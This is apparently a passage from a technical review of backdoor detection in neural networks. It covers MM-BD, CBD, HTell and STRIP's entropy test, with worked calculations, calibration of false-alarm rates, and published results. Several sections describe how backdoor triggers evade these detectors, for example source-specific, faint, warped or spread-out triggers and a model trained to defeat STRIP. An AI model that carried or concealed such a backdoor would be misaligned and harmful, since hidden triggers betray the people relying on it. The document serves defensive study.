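Class subspace orthogonalization, which penalises a search for using a class's own features, can also improve tests of this kind. For MM-BD, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* adds the penalty to the quantity that the optimiser minimises:

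−margin + λ · C(t)

where C(t) is the same similarity measure as in the version for Neural Cleanse. MM-BD then needs a few clean images from each class. In a follow-up on language models, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, summarise the image results: adding the penalty to MM-BD, the pairwise test and Neural Cleanse substantially improved detection and also reduced false alarms. The penalty improves the statistic, but a ten-class model still supplies only nine margins for MM-BD's null distribution.

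A p-value can also be used as a score with no fixed relation to the false-alarm rate. In *No Trust Issues Here*, Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) describe their entry in an international contest to tell clean models from backdoored ones. They took internal activations from real clean images and optimised them to raise the model's confidence in each class. They then set aside the highest class score, fitted an exponential distribution to the rest, and flagged the model if the highest score had a p-value below 0.08. Their entry was 78% accurate, one percentage point behind the winner, while plain MM-BD was about 60% accurate.

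A threshold of 0.08 doesn't mean that the test flags 8% of clean models. Nafisi and colleagues tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and chose the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones, not because it best fit the clean models' scores. If their p-value is the tail probability of a single score, as their description suggests, and a clean model's ten scores really were exponentially distributed, the rule would flag about 84% of clean models. At that rate, an accuracy of 78% would be impossible if half of the contest's models were clean. The threshold may work well for similar models, but its false-alarm rate has to be measured.

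### Ranking a model among clean models

Conformal prediction ranks the suspect model's score against the scores of clean models, without fitting a curve. Suppose a tester has 19 clean models, and the suspect is also clean and comes from the same training process. The suspect's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it is the highest with probability 1/20. Flagging the suspect only if it outscores all the others therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. Dependence between a model's classes doesn't affect this rate, because each model contributes one score. *RPP (2026)* uses the same reasoning for single images, where clean examples are much easier to collect.

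The difficulty is getting the clean models. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, both point out that a buyer who had good clean models for the same task could use one of them instead of the suspect. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead trains a set of "shadow" models with the same architecture as the suspect. The tester trains them on the few clean images available, so they may be too inaccurate to replace it.

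CBD (certified backdoor detector) uses a statistic called local dominant probability. To compute it, the tester picks one correctly classified image from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class. The tester then averages each class's share over the images, and the largest average is the statistic. If every noisy copy in a four-class model keeps its original label, each class has an average share of 1/4. A backdoor with a small, robust trigger tends to make the model assign noisy copies from other classes to the target class, which raises the statistic.

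CBD's false-alarm rate depends on which shadow models the tester trains, so CBD's theorem bounds the distribution of that rate. With 50 shadow models and a threshold of 5%, the bound averages 5.9% and exceeds 10% about one time in nine.

Xiang, Xiong and Li also let the tester discard the highest shadow scores as outliers. They recommend discarding no more than a fifth, and found that this can greatly improve detection with only a small increase in false alarms. The guarantee weakens much more, however, because discarding ten of the 50 scores raises the average bound to about 25%.

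The bound assumes that a shadow model is at least as likely as a genuine clean model to score above any given cut-off. Xiang, Xiong and Li expect this to hold because shadow models learn from less data, which makes their scores more variable, with more large outliers. Whether it holds depends on how the seller trained the suspect model, and a tester with no other clean models can't check it directly.

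CBD also guarantees the detection of some backdoors. It is certain to raise an alarm if

trigger size < σ · [Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

Here the trigger size is the largest L2 change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The cut-off c comes from the shadow models' scores. The robustness π is the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the classifier still assigns to the target class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, c = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the guarantee covers triggers of size up to about 0.77. A more robust trigger makes the attack more reliable but also extends the guarantee to larger triggers.

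Many ordinary triggers are too large for such a guarantee. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a mid-grey background has an L2 size of about 3.5. Xiang, Xiong and Li tested random perturbations no larger than 0.75 with attack success rates above 90%:

| Task | Detected | Guaranteed to be detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
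| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The guarantee also covers only backdoors with a single trigger and a single target class.

### When the clean models come from a different recipe

A false-alarm rate measured on clean models applies to other models only if their scores have a similar distribution. Network design, training data, learning rate and length of training can all change the scores even when a model has no backdoor.

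*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of this kind. Its method, HTell, feeds random numbers directly into the network's final part, the head, which turns internal features into class scores. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, so random inputs should land there more often. For most designs, HTell averages each class's probability over the random inputs and flags the model if the highest average is above a threshold.

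HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. Testing that many clean models narrows the estimate of the false-alarm rate to roughly 1% to 4%. But Yu and colleagues had first trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the settings for each network design, including a threshold that kept false alarms below 5%. The measured rate therefore applies to new models of the same designs from similar training runs.

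HTell's false-alarm rate depends on its settings. It draws its random inputs from a uniform distribution for some architectures and a normal distribution for others. For ResNet-18, switching from uniform to normal inputs raised the false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 8.2% and cut detection from 99.1% to 81.3%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings for new architectures can be difficult, and that detection remains challenging when architectures and datasets vary freely.

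Yu and colleagues' tests of MM-BD show how much results can change between experiments. MM-BD detected only 35.1% of 1,350 backdoored models and flagged 19.4% of 232 clean ones, even though they had retuned its threshold for each combination of dataset and network design. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and they used different attacks and training settings from Wang, Xiang and colleagues. In a separate trial on CIFAR-10, MM-BD flagged 3 of 20 clean ResNet-18 models, 3 of 20 ResNet-34 models and 19 of 20 ResNet-50 models. These are versions of one design with 18, 34 and 50 layers, so a false-alarm rate measured on one network may not hold even for another in the same family.

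A tester with many models from the same source can avoid a fixed threshold by ranking them and inspecting the most suspicious first. Yu and colleagues tried this with mixed collections of clean and backdoored models, and HTell's average precision was above 91% in every case. Average precision is 100% when all the backdoored models rank above all the clean ones. A ranking doesn't show how many of the models have backdoors.

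A tester can sometimes correct for a difference in training. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied language models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a new task. The test compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of several clean fine-tuned models. When the training recipes differed, it flagged 2 of 6 clean models. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor.

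Khilar also shows how to use a maximum over related measurements without assuming they are independent. The test takes the highest score across several parts of the network, then calculates the same maximum for pairs of clean models, so the null distribution includes any dependence between the parts. Someone testing an image classifier could do the same with the highest score across classes. However, six clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and rescaling corrects only for differences in the overall size of the weight changes. If the seller used unusual training data, the tester would need clean models trained on similar data to know what scores to expect.

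## How does prediction entropy expose a triggered image?

STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") uses clean images, which are easier to collect than clean models. It blends them with each incoming image to perturb it, and also uses them to measure the normal entropy of the model's output after this blending.

### From one image to one number

Gao and colleagues check an incoming image x in five steps:

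1. Pick N clean images at random from a held-out set.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of x.
3. Run the model on the N blends and record the class probabilities.
4. Calculate the entropy of each output.
5. Average the N entropies, and flag x if the average is at or below a preset boundary.

A blend is a weighted sum of the two pictures, pixel by pixel, and looks like a double exposure. If both weights are one half, a white pixel over a black one becomes mid-grey. The tester doesn't need the correct label of either picture.

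Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If p_n(i) is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n, the entropy of that output is

H_n = −Σ p_n(i) · log₂ p_n(i)

where the sum runs over all M classes. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all classes are equally likely, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 5.43 bits for 43. The prediction entropy of x is the average over the blends:

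H = (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N) / N

Suppose a backdoored model has three classes, "stop", "give way" and "speed limit", and "speed limit" is the target class. A tester checks an image of a stop sign with and without the trigger, using four blends each time. The outputs below are invented and list the three class probabilities in that order.

| Blend | Output, clean sign | Entropy (bits) | Output, triggered sign | Entropy (bits) |
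|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 1.21 | | 0.02 |

For the third blend of the clean sign, the three terms of the sum are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.26, which add up to 0.92 bits. With a boundary of 0.3 bits, the test would flag the triggered sign and pass the clean one.

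### Why the trigger keeps the output fixed

A network with an input-agnostic backdoor predicts the target class whenever the trigger appears, whatever else is in the picture. Blending a second picture into a triggered image mostly changes the content around the trigger, so it has little effect on the output. The prediction for a clean image depends on its ordinary content, so blending can make the output less certain or change the label.

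Gao and colleagues illustrate this with their backdoored digit classifier, whose target class is 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted labels varied. When they stamped the corner square on the same 8 and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time. It also predicted 7 for all 1,000 blends of each of three other stamped digits.

The trigger has to survive the blending, which can halve its contrast. It often does, because a network also responds to patterns that only resemble its trigger. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found a similar stability when they added random noise to images instead of a second picture. In their experiments on clothing images and CIFAR-10, noise rarely changed the label of an image with a working trigger, even though such an image still looks like its original class apart from a small patch.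 Noise changed the labels of clean images more often. The effect was stronger for triggers with higher success rates.

STRIP therefore works best against reliable attacks. An attacker can weaken the signal by making the backdoor depend on the rest of the picture, as a source-specific backdoor does.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The statistic that Gao and colleagues propose averages the model's uncertainty about each blend. They describe it as a measure of how random the predicted classes are, but it doesn't compare the labels of different blends.

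Suppose the model labels two blends of a clean stop sign as "stop" and two as "speed limit", each with a probability of 0.998. The labels differ, but each output has an entropy of only 0.02 bits. The average entropy is therefore the same as for the triggered sign, so STRIP flags the clean sign.

A statistic that responds to changes of label can be calculated by averaging the outputs first and taking the entropy afterwards. Let p̄(i) be the average probability of class i over the N blends. The entropy of this averaged output splits into two parts:

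H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H_n + (1/N) Σ D(p_n ‖ p̄)

The first part is STRIP's prediction entropy. The second is a disagreement term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each output and the averaged one:

D(p_n ‖ p̄) = Σ p_n(i) · log₂ [p_n(i) / p̄(i)]

This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

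D(p_n ‖ p̄) = −H_n − Σ p_n(i) · log₂ p̄(i)

When we average over the blends, p_n(i) in the last sum becomes p̄(i), so that sum, with its minus sign, equals H(p̄). The average divergence is therefore H(p̄) minus the mean entropy, which confirms the split.

| Image | Mean entropy (STRIP) | Disagreement | Entropy of averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign, uncertain outputs | 1.21 | 0.37 | 1.58 |
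| Triggered sign | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Clean sign, confident outputs that differ | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The same split is standard in research on uncertainty, where the outputs usually come from several models run on one image. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) interprets the second term as disagreement and uses it to choose which examples are most worth labelling. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) gives the form with the divergence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the case in the last row, where each model assigns high probability to a different class, so the mean entropy is low but the entropy of the averaged output is high.

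This case probably matters for real digit classifiers. Clean digits in Gao and colleagues' main experiment had a mean entropy of 0.196 bits, about that of a two-way split of 97% to 3%. At most a fifth of the blends could have had an entropy of 1 bit or more. The network therefore gave one label a high probability for most blends, even though the blends of a single clean digit received several different labels. STRIP ignores most of that variation in labels. For CIFAR-10, the clean mean was about 1 bit, close to that of a 60% to 40% split, which allows a much larger entropy gap between clean and triggered images.

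Including the disagreement term would raise the scores of clean digits, but it would also raise those of some triggered images. For example, if the trigger is obscured in five of 100 blends, the model might give those five the same non-target label and the other 95 the target label, all with full confidence. The mean entropy is then still zero, while the entropy of the averaged output is 0.29 bits. STRIP uses the mean entropy, so its score is less affected when a trigger occasionally fails.

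Grosse and colleagues instead keep only the label of each noisy copy and calculate the entropy of the label frequencies. This entropy is 1 bit for the confidently classified stop sign in the last row. It is zero for an image whose copies all produce probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the same order, although the mean entropy of those outputs is 1.57 bits.

### Setting the boundary from clean images

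To set the boundary, Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation σ, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, so the boundary for a 1% false-alarm rate is

μ − 2.326 · σ

For CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two triggers, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. The formula gives 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27, and the published boundary is 0.28. Rounding in the mean and standard deviation is enough to explain the difference.

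The normal curve also fits the far tail of these data. The lowest entropy among the 2,000 clean images was 0.029 bits, or 3.14 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution would put between one and two of 2,000 images that low. The normal curve works less well when clean entropies are close to zero. For digits with the corner square, the formula gives a negative boundary at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Entropy can't be negative, so the test would never flag an image.

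Each model needs its own boundary. The CIFAR-10 boundary of 0.28 would flag about 87% of clean digits if a tester applied it to the digit classifier. Gao and colleagues present the model-specific boundary as an advantage over Neural Cleanse, for which testers must choose a single threshold for all models based on experience with other models.

A tester can also set the entropy boundary without assuming a normal distribution. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) do this in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, a follow-up that extends STRIP to text and audio. They sort the entropies of 2,000 clean images and take the 20th lowest as the boundary for a 1% false-alarm rate. This works for any shape of distribution, but the boundary depends on a few extreme images, so the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

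*IDEA* (2026) tests this kind of boundary on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. It sets a STRIP boundary by conformal calibration, which also uses ranks, from 1,000 clean steps of an agent's work, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The highest-scoring application of the test flagged 1.1% of another 1,000 clean steps, which is one more false alarm than intended and well within chance.

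Software packages set the entropy boundary differently, so two results labelled "STRIP" may not be comparable. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, part of a benchmark for backdoor defences, records the lowest and highest entropies among the clean images and flags anything outside that range, including images with unusually high entropy. The false-alarm rate falls as the number of clean images grows, averaging about 2% with 100 images and about 0.2% with 1,000.

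The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.poison_mitigation* has a default rate of 1%, which its documentation calls the false acceptance rate. Gao and colleagues use that term for the miss rate, the share of triggered images that the test fails to detect. But the function that prepares the defence receives only clean validation images, which can set only the false-alarm rate. The procedure therefore doesn't ensure that the test misses 1% of triggered images, as the name suggests.

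### The original results

In 2019 Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of task and trigger, with one backdoored network for each. They used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per combination and blended every image with 100 others. The table shows the results with the boundary set for a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Task and trigger | Clean mean (bits) | Clean standard deviation | Boundary | Miss rate |
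|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, corner square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Digits, heart shape | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, which is true of the average but not of the corner-square trigger. They also suggest that most missed images are harmless because the trigger has failed, and they show examples from CIFAR-10. But trigger failure can't explain most of the missed digits. STRIP missed 37 of the 2,000 stamped digits, while the attack success rate of 99.86% implies that the trigger should have failed on only about three.

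On CIFAR-10, entropy separated triggered images from clean ones by a wide margin. With the small trigger, the highest entropy of any triggered image was 0.000000008 bits, so the network must have assigned one class a probability within a ten-millionth of 1 for every blend. The large trigger left a smaller gap, with a maximum of 0.005 bits for triggered images and a minimum of 0.092 for clean ones. Each row of the table comes from a single trained model, so these results are much stronger evidence about the images than about other networks.

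Two weaknesses of the anomaly index did not affect STRIP in these experiments. One is its dependence on trigger size. Gao and colleagues laid a cartoon cat over the entire image at 70% transparency, and the lowest clean entropy (0.0035 bits) was still above the highest triggered one (0.0024 bits). A larger sample of clean images might well have closed this thin margin, but a threshold that allows a few false alarms would be higher and so less likely to miss triggered images. With a small, almost invisible trigger at 90% transparency, STRIP missed 0.1% of triggered images at a 0.5% false-alarm rate.

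STRIP can detect triggered images even when a model has backdoors to many target classes. It doesn't compare classes with one another, so extra backdoors don't mask a triggered image's low entropy. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, each with its own target class. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any trigger.

The follow-up repeated the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests on networks with 20 and 44 layers, and STRIP again missed no triggered images. This time Gao and colleagues blended images from each dataset with images from the other. The pictures used for blending therefore don't have to come from the model's own task, although the clean images used to set the boundary do.

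Gao and colleagues backdoored all but one of their image models themselves. The exception was the sample traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues released with Neural Cleanse. On this model, STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 5.95% at a rate of 5%. The trigger fails on 2.56% of images. Even if STRIP missed all of those, at the 3% rate it also missed almost 5% of the images on which the trigger works. Gao and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate to the weaker attack.

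When a model has few classes, the choice of what to blend in matters more. The follow-up tested a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, replacing random words in each review with words from other reviews. With replacement words from both classes, STRIP missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at a false-alarm rate of 3%. Using only words from the class opposite to the model's prediction cut the misses to 2.05%. Words from the same class tend to confirm the prediction, which keeps the entropy of clean reviews low. Someone testing a two-class image model could try the same change, though images may not behave like text.

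Later comparisons by other researchers confirm STRIP's good results for simple patches but not for all triggers. *NCCR* (2025) gives STRIP scores of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, for ordinary patch backdoors in CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models, but only 0.63 to 0.74 for three kinds of trigger that spread over the image. In *IDEA*'s tests on agents, STRIP detected 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger and at most 16.9% of steps with any other type. *STEP* (2026) reports almost perfect separation in an audio model for two trigger sounds that work on any recording, and likewise attributes this to triggers that dominate the prediction.

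### The number of blends and the running time

A larger N makes the average more precise but requires more runs of the model. Two sources of variation contribute to the spread of clean entropies: images differ in their long-run averages, and the blends of each image vary around its average. If these have standard deviations σ_b and σ_w, and the blends are independent, the spread of the clean entropies is

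σ = √(σ_b² + σ_w² / N)

More blends reduce only the second part. With σ_b = 0.2 and σ_w = 0.5, for example, σ falls from 0.54 bits for a single blend to 0.25 for ten and 0.21 for 100. Gao and colleagues choose N by increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean entropies hardly changes. A tester can do this without triggered images.

For the traffic-sign model, the rule gave about ten blends. Results on triggered images confirmed this choice, because with about ten or more blends, every triggered image had lower entropy than every clean one. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses 20 blends by default.

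The tester has to set the boundary with the same N they will use in service. In the example above, a boundary chosen for 1% false alarms with 100 blends would produce about 3% with ten, because averages over fewer blends are noisier.

On a Tesla K80 graphics card, the 20-layer traffic-sign network took 4.63 milliseconds to classify an image. Creating ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, so the check added 6.125 milliseconds, or 1.32 times the ordinary running time. Classifying ten blends takes little longer than classifying one image because the card processes many images at once. Gao and colleagues point out that the blends can also run in parallel on separate copies of the model, which would shorten the delay but not reduce the amount of computing. A tester using the model through a paid service has to pay for ten extra predictions per image, or 100 with the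 setting used in the main experiments.

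## When is low entropy a sign of compromise?

Low prediction entropy shows only that the model stayed confident when the tester blended other pictures into an image. A trigger can cause this, but a model that is confident about almost everything also produces low entropy, and some triggers raise entropy instead. Low entropy is good evidence of a trigger if the trigger works on images of every class and still works after blending, the model is normally unsure about blends of clean images, and the tested images resemble those used to set the entropy threshold. The test can reveal a backdoor only if the tested images include one with the trigger.

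### Triggers that depend on the class

The trigger of a source-specific backdoor works only on images from certain classes, so blending in a picture from another class can stop the trigger from working and raise the entropy.

Gao and colleagues tested this on their CIFAR-10 backdoor, whose trigger worked 98.20% of the time on its seven source classes. They compared 2,000 clean images with 2,000 triggered images from the source classes. The two entropy distributions differed, and images with extremely low entropy were more likely to carry the trigger. But a tester would need known triggered images to learn how to separate the two groups, and Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is not effective against source-specific triggers.

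An attacker whose trigger works on fewer source classes should be even harder to detect. With seven source classes, 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures come from a class on which the trigger works, so most blends leave the backdoor active. With one source class, that share falls to 10%.

*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested STRIP against ten kinds of backdoor. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image has lower entropy than a randomly chosen clean one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Against TaCT, a source-specific backdoor, STRIP's AUC was 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on traffic signs.

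### Triggers that fade in a blend

A faint trigger can still be robust. Gao and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 models with the same small trigger at different levels of transparency and set each model's detection boundary for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

| Transparency | Attack success rate | Highest entropy of a triggered image (bits) | Boundary (bits) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.000004 | 0.100 | 0% |
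| 60% | 100% | Practically 0 | 0.146 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.017 | 0.155 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.017 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.622 | 0.225 | 0.1% |

At 90% transparency, the trigger supplies only a tenth of the colour of each pixel it covers, and blending with equal weights reduces that to a twentieth. The network still responded to the trigger, presumably because training on a faint trigger had made it sensitive to faint versions of the pattern.

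The position and type of the trigger matter more. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested STRIP on 376 models, each with a fixed trigger. The triggers included patches of three sizes in four positions, patterns spread over the image, added noise and Instagram-style photo filters. STRIP's boundary was meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Task | Triggered images flagged (mean) | Standard deviation across models | Clean images flagged |
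|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 49.8% | 33.0 points | 1.8% |
| Clothing | 71.9% | 36.1 points | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 24.1 points | 3.0% |
| Traffic signs | 26.2% | 37.4 points | 0.0% |

The large standard deviations show that few models had detection rates near the average. If STRIP caught every triggered image in 26.2% of the traffic-sign models and none in the rest, the standard deviation would be 44 points. The actual standard deviation is 37.4 points, not far below that, so STRIP must have worked well on some of these models and failed almost completely on many others.

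The entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped substantially when the trigger was a filter, a spread-out pattern or placed near the main object. In some traffic-sign models with a trigger on the sign itself, triggered images had higher entropies than clean ones. Kiourti and colleagues also trained 33 models that respond to a set of patterns in varying positions. STRIP flagged 88% to 97% of triggered images on three of the tasks, but only 16.5% on traffic signs.

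Blending can remove a trigger. In one example, a triggered traffic sign was added to a picture that was white where the trigger lay. The trigger disappeared, and the model gave the second picture's label. The blending weights affect how often this happens. Adding two pictures and capping each pixel at white erases any trigger under a white area, while averaging them leaves the trigger with half its contrast.

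The results justify caution about STRIP, but their comparison of it with MISA, Kiourti and colleagues' own detector, is less fair. MISA looks for pixels or internal features with unusual influence on the label, then pastes them into other images to test whether they force the same label. It flagged 99.3% of triggered traffic signs but also 18.7% of clean ones, whereas STRIP flagged almost no clean images because its boundary for that task was so strict.

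In later comparisons, too, STRIP's performance depends on the trigger. The next table shows Xian and colleagues' AUC scores alongside error rates that *RPP* (2026) reports for balanced CIFAR-10 data.

| Trigger | AUC, CIFAR-10 (Xian and colleagues) | AUC, traffic signs (Xian and colleagues) | Triggered images flagged (*RPP*) | Clean images flagged (*RPP*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed pattern | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98.5% | 10.3% |
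| Faint picture over the whole image | 0.61 | 0.80 | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Pattern tuned to chosen neurons | 0.55 | 0.50 | 33.1% | 11.0% |
| Faint stripes | 0.72 | 0.41 | 94.3% | 22.1% |
| Different pattern for each image | 0.68 | 0.80 | 48.6% | 19.7% |
| Warping | 0.39 | 0.54 | 13.3% | 29.9% |

In *RPP*'s warping experiment, STRIP flagged clean images more than twice as often as triggered ones, so a flag was evidence against a trigger. Blending a warped image with an unwarped one leaves two sets of edges, which probably hides the distortion that the model learned to recognise.

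STRIP's results for faint-picture triggers are harder to explain. Gao and colleagues' cartoon cat gave perfect separation of clean and triggered images, while Xian and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.61 for a similar trigger on the same task. Xian's team repeated each experiment ten times, whereas the cartoon cat result came from one model. Differences in network design and training may also contribute, so a tester can't predict STRIP's performance from the type of trigger alone.

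Some missed images do no harm because they don't activate the backdoor. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which presents a detector for pretrained vision networks, reports that the attack still succeeded on 49% of the images the detector missed, compared with 90% of those it caught. A miss rate that counts every stamped image therefore overstates the danger. The 93.7% detection rate for patches in *IDEA*'s tests on agents likewise counts all triggered steps, including those on which the agent didn't follow the trigger.

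### Models that are confident about clean blends

If a model confidently classifies blends of clean pictures, their entropies are already close to zero, and a trigger can lower them only slightly. Gao and colleagues' digit classifier had this problem, and a very strict entropy boundary for it was negative.

Uneven training data can make a model overconfident too. *RPP* reports tests in which nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had fewer training images than the remaining one, which was the target class. The attack success rate was above 90% throughout. For a simple fixed pattern, STRIP performed as follows:

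| Size of the largest class relative to the smallest | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 19.7% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| 200 | 18.6% | 20.1% |

At a ratio of 200, triggered images were no more likely to be flagged than clean ones. *RPP* attributes the false alarms to clean images from the small classes, which can have naturally low entropy. The experiments screened training images rather than images received by a deployed model. A model tends to be more confident about images it was trained on, which may explain why STRIP flagged 10% of clean images even when the classes were balanced.

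Low accuracy weakened detection much less in the one case that Gao and colleagues tried. They planted a backdoor in a shallow CIFAR-10 network that was only about 70% accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images, compared with none for the more accurate eight-layer network.

### Clean entropies that are too high

Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 model built to defeat it. The entropy gap between clean and triggered images vanished, while the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time and accuracy on clean images was 86.61%. A threshold set from this model's clean images would therefore have missed most triggered images.

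However, the entropies of the clean images showed that the model was compromised. They were always above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32, whereas the clean average in an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger was 1.11 bits. A prediction has an entropy of about 3.0 bits if, for example, it gives one class a probability of 35% and each of the other nine about 7%. It is strange for a model that labels 87% of unblended images correctly to be this uncertain about almost every blend. The entropies also no longer followed a bell curve, and Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal distribution on traffic signs.

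A tester should therefore look at the clean entropies before using them to set a boundary. Software that calculates the boundary automatically would hide this warning. Later attacks have reduced STRIP's detection to roughly chance, but the comparisons include detection scores rather than clean entropies, so we can't tell from them whether the warning has disappeared.

### Images that differ from the calibration set

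The calibration set is the set of clean images used to set the boundary. If the images in use differ from those, the false-alarm rate can change even if the model and the boundary stay the same.

Suppose clean entropies follow a normal distribution and the tester sets the boundary for 1% false alarms. If a new camera takes clearer pictures and lowers the average entropy by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 9.2%. If fog raises the average by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.04%. However, a trigger that works less reliably in fog may be easier to miss.

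Some detectors seem to depend less on the calibration set. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the attention weights inside a vision transformer. Each layer has several attention heads, which normally focus on different parts of the image. A patch trigger tends to make nearly all the heads focus on the same place, while a faint overlay makes some heads concentrate on a few tiles and others spread their weight widely. DetectViT measures both effects and flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average for clean images.

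The clean images came from unrelated collections, such as photographs of food, flowers or pets, and 64 to 128 were enough. With 128 images, DetectViT flagged every triggered image and 0.17% of clean ones in a test on CLIP. That false-alarm rate is below the 0.27% maximum expected if both scores are normally distributed, so thresholds set with unrelated images worked well in that test.

A tester may not be able to set STRIP's boundary with pictures of food, because prediction entropy depends on how clearly a picture belongs to one of the model's classes, and a traffic-sign model has no class for a pizza. DetectViT's scores depend on where the attention heads' weights fall, which may vary less between subjects. Unlike STRIP, DetectViT requires access to the model's internals.

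### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

Xian and colleagues' framework turns any score for an image into a test with a limit on false alarms. For prediction entropy, the tester chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and an accepted probability δ that the true rate will exceed it. With n clean calibration images, the boundary is the entropy below which this share of them lies:

α − √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The square root is a safety margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration images below any given entropy differs from the true share by at most this margin, so the true false-alarm rate is at most α.

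With 1,000 calibration images and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, the tester must set the boundary so that only 0.7% of the calibration images fall below it. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would require more than 18,400 images.

The margin is this large because it covers every possible boundary at once. A tester who decides beforehand to use the lowest calibration entropy as the boundary needs far fewer images. The false-alarm rate then exceeds 1% only if all n calibration images have entropies above the lowest 1% of the distribution, which has probability 0.99^n. With 299 images, this probability is below 5%. However, the boundary is very strict and may miss more triggered images.

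Both guarantees assume that the calibration images and the clean images in use are independent draws from the same distribution, so neither applies to the new camera or the fog. The scores must also be independent, so for STRIP the pictures used for blending must be separate from the calibration set. Blending calibration images with one another would make their entropies slightly dependent.

Neither guarantee covers triggered images that the test misses. Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a detection rate without assuming something about the triggered images. They derive the most powerful test for a simple case, in which clean data follow a normal distribution, the classifier is linear, and the trigger is a fixed addition of known size. The most effective trigger then points in the same direction as the classifier's weights, so a tester can calculate it from the model, but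 this method doesn't work for deep networks.

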